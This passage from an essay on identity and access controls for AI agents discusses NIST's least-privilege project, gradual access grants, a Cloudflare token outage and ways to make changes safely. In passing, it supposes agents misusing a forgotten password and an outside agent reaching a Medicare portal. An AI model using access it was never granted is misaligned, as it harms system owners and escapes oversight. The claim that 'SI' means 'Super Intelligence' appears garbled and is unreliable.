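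The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". The Australian guidance partly answers this by recommending that agents start with little access and gain more as they prove reliable, but a good record doesn't show how an agent will behave the first time it finds a forgotten password.

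Booth and colleagues also limit the initial project to agents inside an organisation, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore help a company control its own coding agents, but not identify an outside agent like the one at the Medicare portal. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of public comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page lists a draft project description as a later step and now calls the systems "SI agents", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

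### When the remedy could cause an outage

The main objection to these controls is that changing something nobody understands can cause an outage. This happened to Cloudflare in January 2023, ten months before the intrusion. It released a feature to show customers when each service token was last used, so that they could safely remove unused ones. According to Cloudflare, the release accidentally overwrote other information about the tokens and invalidated those of the affected accounts. Two of these accounts ran several of Cloudflare's own services, which began to fail.

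Nobody had even tried to remove a token, so the objection also applies to preparatory work, including the tools that help owners decide what is safe to delete. Knight's staff had similarly spread a fault while trying to fix it.

One reply is that leaving old automation alone doesn't prevent outages, and may let an attacker or an agent cause one at a worse time. A company can schedule its own changes for a quiet morning with the right people present. This argument is persuasive for a credential that has been stolen or that opens a live database, but weaker for an old reporting job on an isolated machine, where a change carries an immediate risk and an attack may never come.

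Owners can also reduce the risk by making changes gradually and making sure they can undo them. Cloudflare could have released its feature to a few unimportant accounts first and saved a copy of the information it might overwrite. Staff can set a new gateway to record requests without blocking any for the first few weeks, so that they see what it would have blocked. Decoys and separate backups are good early steps when nobody understands the old system, because they require little or no change to it.

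The objection is strongest where even a brief failure could hurt people. A waterworks can't suspend a controller's account just to find out what depends on it, but it can make the change during a planned shutdown, with an engineer at the manual controls. Until then, it is usually safer to leave the controller as it is, check which connections the plant needs to operate, and then restrict which machines can reach the controller.
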